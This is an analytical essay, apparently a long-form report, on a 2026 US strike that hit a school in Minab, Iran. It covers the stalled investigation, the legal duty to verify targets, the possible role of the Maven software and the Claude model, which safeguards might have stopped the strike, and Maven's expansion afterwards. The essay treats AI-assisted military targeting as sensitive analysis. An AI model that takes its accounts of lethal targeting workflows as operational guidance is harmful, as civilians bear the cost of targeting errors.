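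Trump later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted that anyone could reach a firm conclusion. He also suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closer to an admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg.

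A general from outside Central Command submitted the inquiry's findings in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end". By early July, Central Command still held the report, and nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen quotes a source who said the command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, although officers still planning strikes could have learned from them. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and had taken longer because the failures went back years and involved many layers of the military.

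Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when Newsweek published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021 and gave details in less than a month.

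In its report of 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had targeted the school building itself, and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit it by accident (Anzalone, 2026, in *UN Report*). EconoTimes reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that American forces had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian object. The mission reached a similar view of a strike on a sports facility (Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Its experts also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity (Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

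The mission's finding is consistent with the leaked accounts on the physical facts. The planners aimed at the building and hit it, apparently believing that it belonged to the navy. Whether that was a crime depends on what they knew and which risks they ignored. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also lower than the one a criminal court would need to convict.

### Was it feasible to verify the target?

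The duty to do what is feasible to verify a target is demanding in this case, because the target was a fixed building that had been a school for about a decade. The United States also chose when to start the war, so its staff could have checked the building before the order to attack, even if they had little time afterwards.

The checks would have taken little effort. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and a recent satellite image would have shown the walls and the separate entrance. Seven-year-old imagery is far older than the 90 days that the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction allowed for estimates of civilian harm. That limit may no longer apply, but it indicates what American forces once considered practicable.

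A defender of the commanders could reply that speed on the first day had military value, because Iranian missiles and boats might disperse. That could justify a quick decision about a launcher on a lorry or a moored boat, but it is a weaker reason for not checking a fixed building before the campaign began.

The reported warnings may matter most, because under the Pentagon's 2023 manual a building is presumed to be protected. An officer who knows that the information on a building is severely out of date has reason to doubt that it overcomes this presumption. But if the software attached the same warning to hundreds of targets, officers may have come to treat it as routine. Investigators would need to establish who saw a warning about this building and how it was worded.

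Amnesty International argued that if American forces had failed to take precautions such as warning civilians, they had recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack, which investigators should treat as a possible war crime. It also told Iran to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Iran may share some blame for running a school beside a base, but that would not release the attacker from the duty to verify the target. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) treats the strike as an intelligence failure and argues that the law requires the military to learn from it and reform.

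### Maven, Claude and the target

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes several kinds of software within Maven. Computer-vision models label objects in images, and other software compares the aircraft or missiles available for a strike. Large language models answer questions in ordinary English, analyse documents that users upload and help develop courses of action.

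Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language-model functions until then. The day before the strike, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it, but gave them six months to do so. News organisations have reported that the military used Claude through Maven in the Iran war.

Most claims about Claude concern the whole campaign. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents and Maven used the results. Forecast International also doubts a common press description of Claude's role. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that staff used Maven to choose the best-placed unit for each strike and plan the attack, but does not say which model did what.

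No public evidence shows that Claude or any other generative model selected the school, wrote its target file or summarised the intelligence on it. According to an account in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, the cause was old data in a greatly accelerated process, not a language model. The recommendation that Bloomberg describes could have come from software that sorted existing database entries without generating text.

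A generative model might still have been involved. If an analyst asked Claude to summarise the file, it could have restated the old label in fluent prose without adding any evidence. If Claude also had the analyst's note from 2019, it might have pointed out the contradiction. The inquiry could settle this by publishing the logs for this one target.

Even if Claude did contribute, the case would provide little evidence about models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had kept its last two restrictions, and neither would have applied to a target that officers approved.

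### Which guardrail would have stopped the strike?

Correcting the database would have been the most direct remedy. If the analyst's note had reached the main database in 2019, the military would probably have removed the building from its target list long before anyone used Maven to plan this war. The failure began years before Hegseth took office, which weakens any account that blames only his policies. But the officials who could have corrected this entry were also responsible for many other entries. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. A force that knows its records are unreliable also needs a check just before the strike.

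More civilian-protection staff could have provided that check. Wes Bryant told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the Center's work on updating the no-strike lists. He also said the lists were well known to be out of date while he worked there, so a full staff had not yet fixed them. The programme began in 2022 and had not found the Minab school by the time the cuts started.

Before the cuts, Central Command's ten specialists could have reviewed 1,000 first-day targets in roughly 12 or 13 working days, at an hour per target. One person would have needed about 125. The full team could have finished if it had received the list a few weeks before the war, but not if commanders added most of the targets in the last days of February. The school was easy to identify, so such a review would have had a good chance of catching it.

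Stricter rules of engagement would have helped only if they dealt with verification. A ban on strikes with foreseeable civilian deaths would not have stopped planners who thought they were attacking a naval building. Sending the decision to a higher rank might not have helped either, as senior commanders had reportedly bypassed the warnings. A rule requiring recent imagery before any strike on a fixed target would have been more useful, particularly if the software blocked the target until someone supplied the imagery.

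The ROE for the campaign are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Hegseth's promise of "maximum authorities" removed such a rule. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Bloomberg's sources lend some support to the link with the cuts. The link to his rhetoric is more speculative, though officers who constantly hear demands for speed may be quicker to dismiss a warning.

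A model that refused more requests would probably have made no difference, because the record described a military site and nothing in the request would have looked improper. A model that compared the record with public maps and recent images might have saved the children. Whether a model makes that comparison depends more on what information it receives and what its users ask it to do than on how readily it refuses.

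Several of these measures could each have been enough, which gives the critics' third link some support. The error was already in the database, and the strike went ahead after Hegseth had cut the staff most likely to look for civilians. But the error came from human record-keeping and Maven passed it on, so this case doesn't test the critics' argument about errors that a generative model makes itself.

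### More AI after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir responded with dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Palantir said the new functions would "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The military also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

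With these changes, the officials who knew the most about the failure decided to use AI for more of the checking. Their decision counts against the simple story that AI caused the deaths and that less AI would prevent future ones. AI suits the task because software can compare thousands of entries with public maps in the time an analyst needs for a few. The Decoder mentions a proposal to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person.

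The remedy has two weaknesses. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so it may keep flagging the same bad entry until a person changes it. And if commanders bypassed the old warnings to save time, they could bypass the new ones too. A flag helps only if somebody has to resolve it before the strike. The Pentagon has published no figures on how many wrong targets the revised software finds or misses.

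Larry Lewis, the analyst who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that past civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that only copies current tasks can speed up such errors. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't provide them. The changes to Maven suggest that suppliers can add such features once a customer asks.

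Lewis also thinks that checking the results of a strike matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. The response has been poor on that point. The Intercept reports that the few remaining staff at the civilian-protection centre may not investigate incidents such as Minab. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public explanation after AI-supported strikes cause grave harm. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded Maven. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

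### From one strike to the whole campaign

The Minab strike proves that an outdated record can pass through an AI-assisted process and several human reviews and lead to a mass killing. But one case is not enough to calculate an error rate. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and outsiders do not know how many others hit the wrong place. The Minab strike would be consistent with a total of ten such errors, or about one in 1,350 strikes, but also with 500, or one in 27.

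No one can be sure what would have happened without Maven. The compound was a fixed target on an old list, near a strait that both sides wanted to control, so planners might have attacked it on the first day anyway. But CSIS estimates that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes in the first 24 hours as was possible before. A force limited to about 100 targets might have left out a minor naval base, or spent longer on each building in it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers of AI-assisted targets generally have very little time and that "mistakes will be made", though he was not referring to the person who reviewed this school.

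A comparison across many strikes would be stronger evidence than any single case. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, examined the first American uses of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced the technology, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The rise does not prove that AI caused it, since commanders may have changed their rules or the number of strikes at the same time. To make a similar comparison for Iran, investigators would need the same information about each target: the age of its intelligence, the warnings attached to it, the time a reviewer spent on it and what the missile hit.
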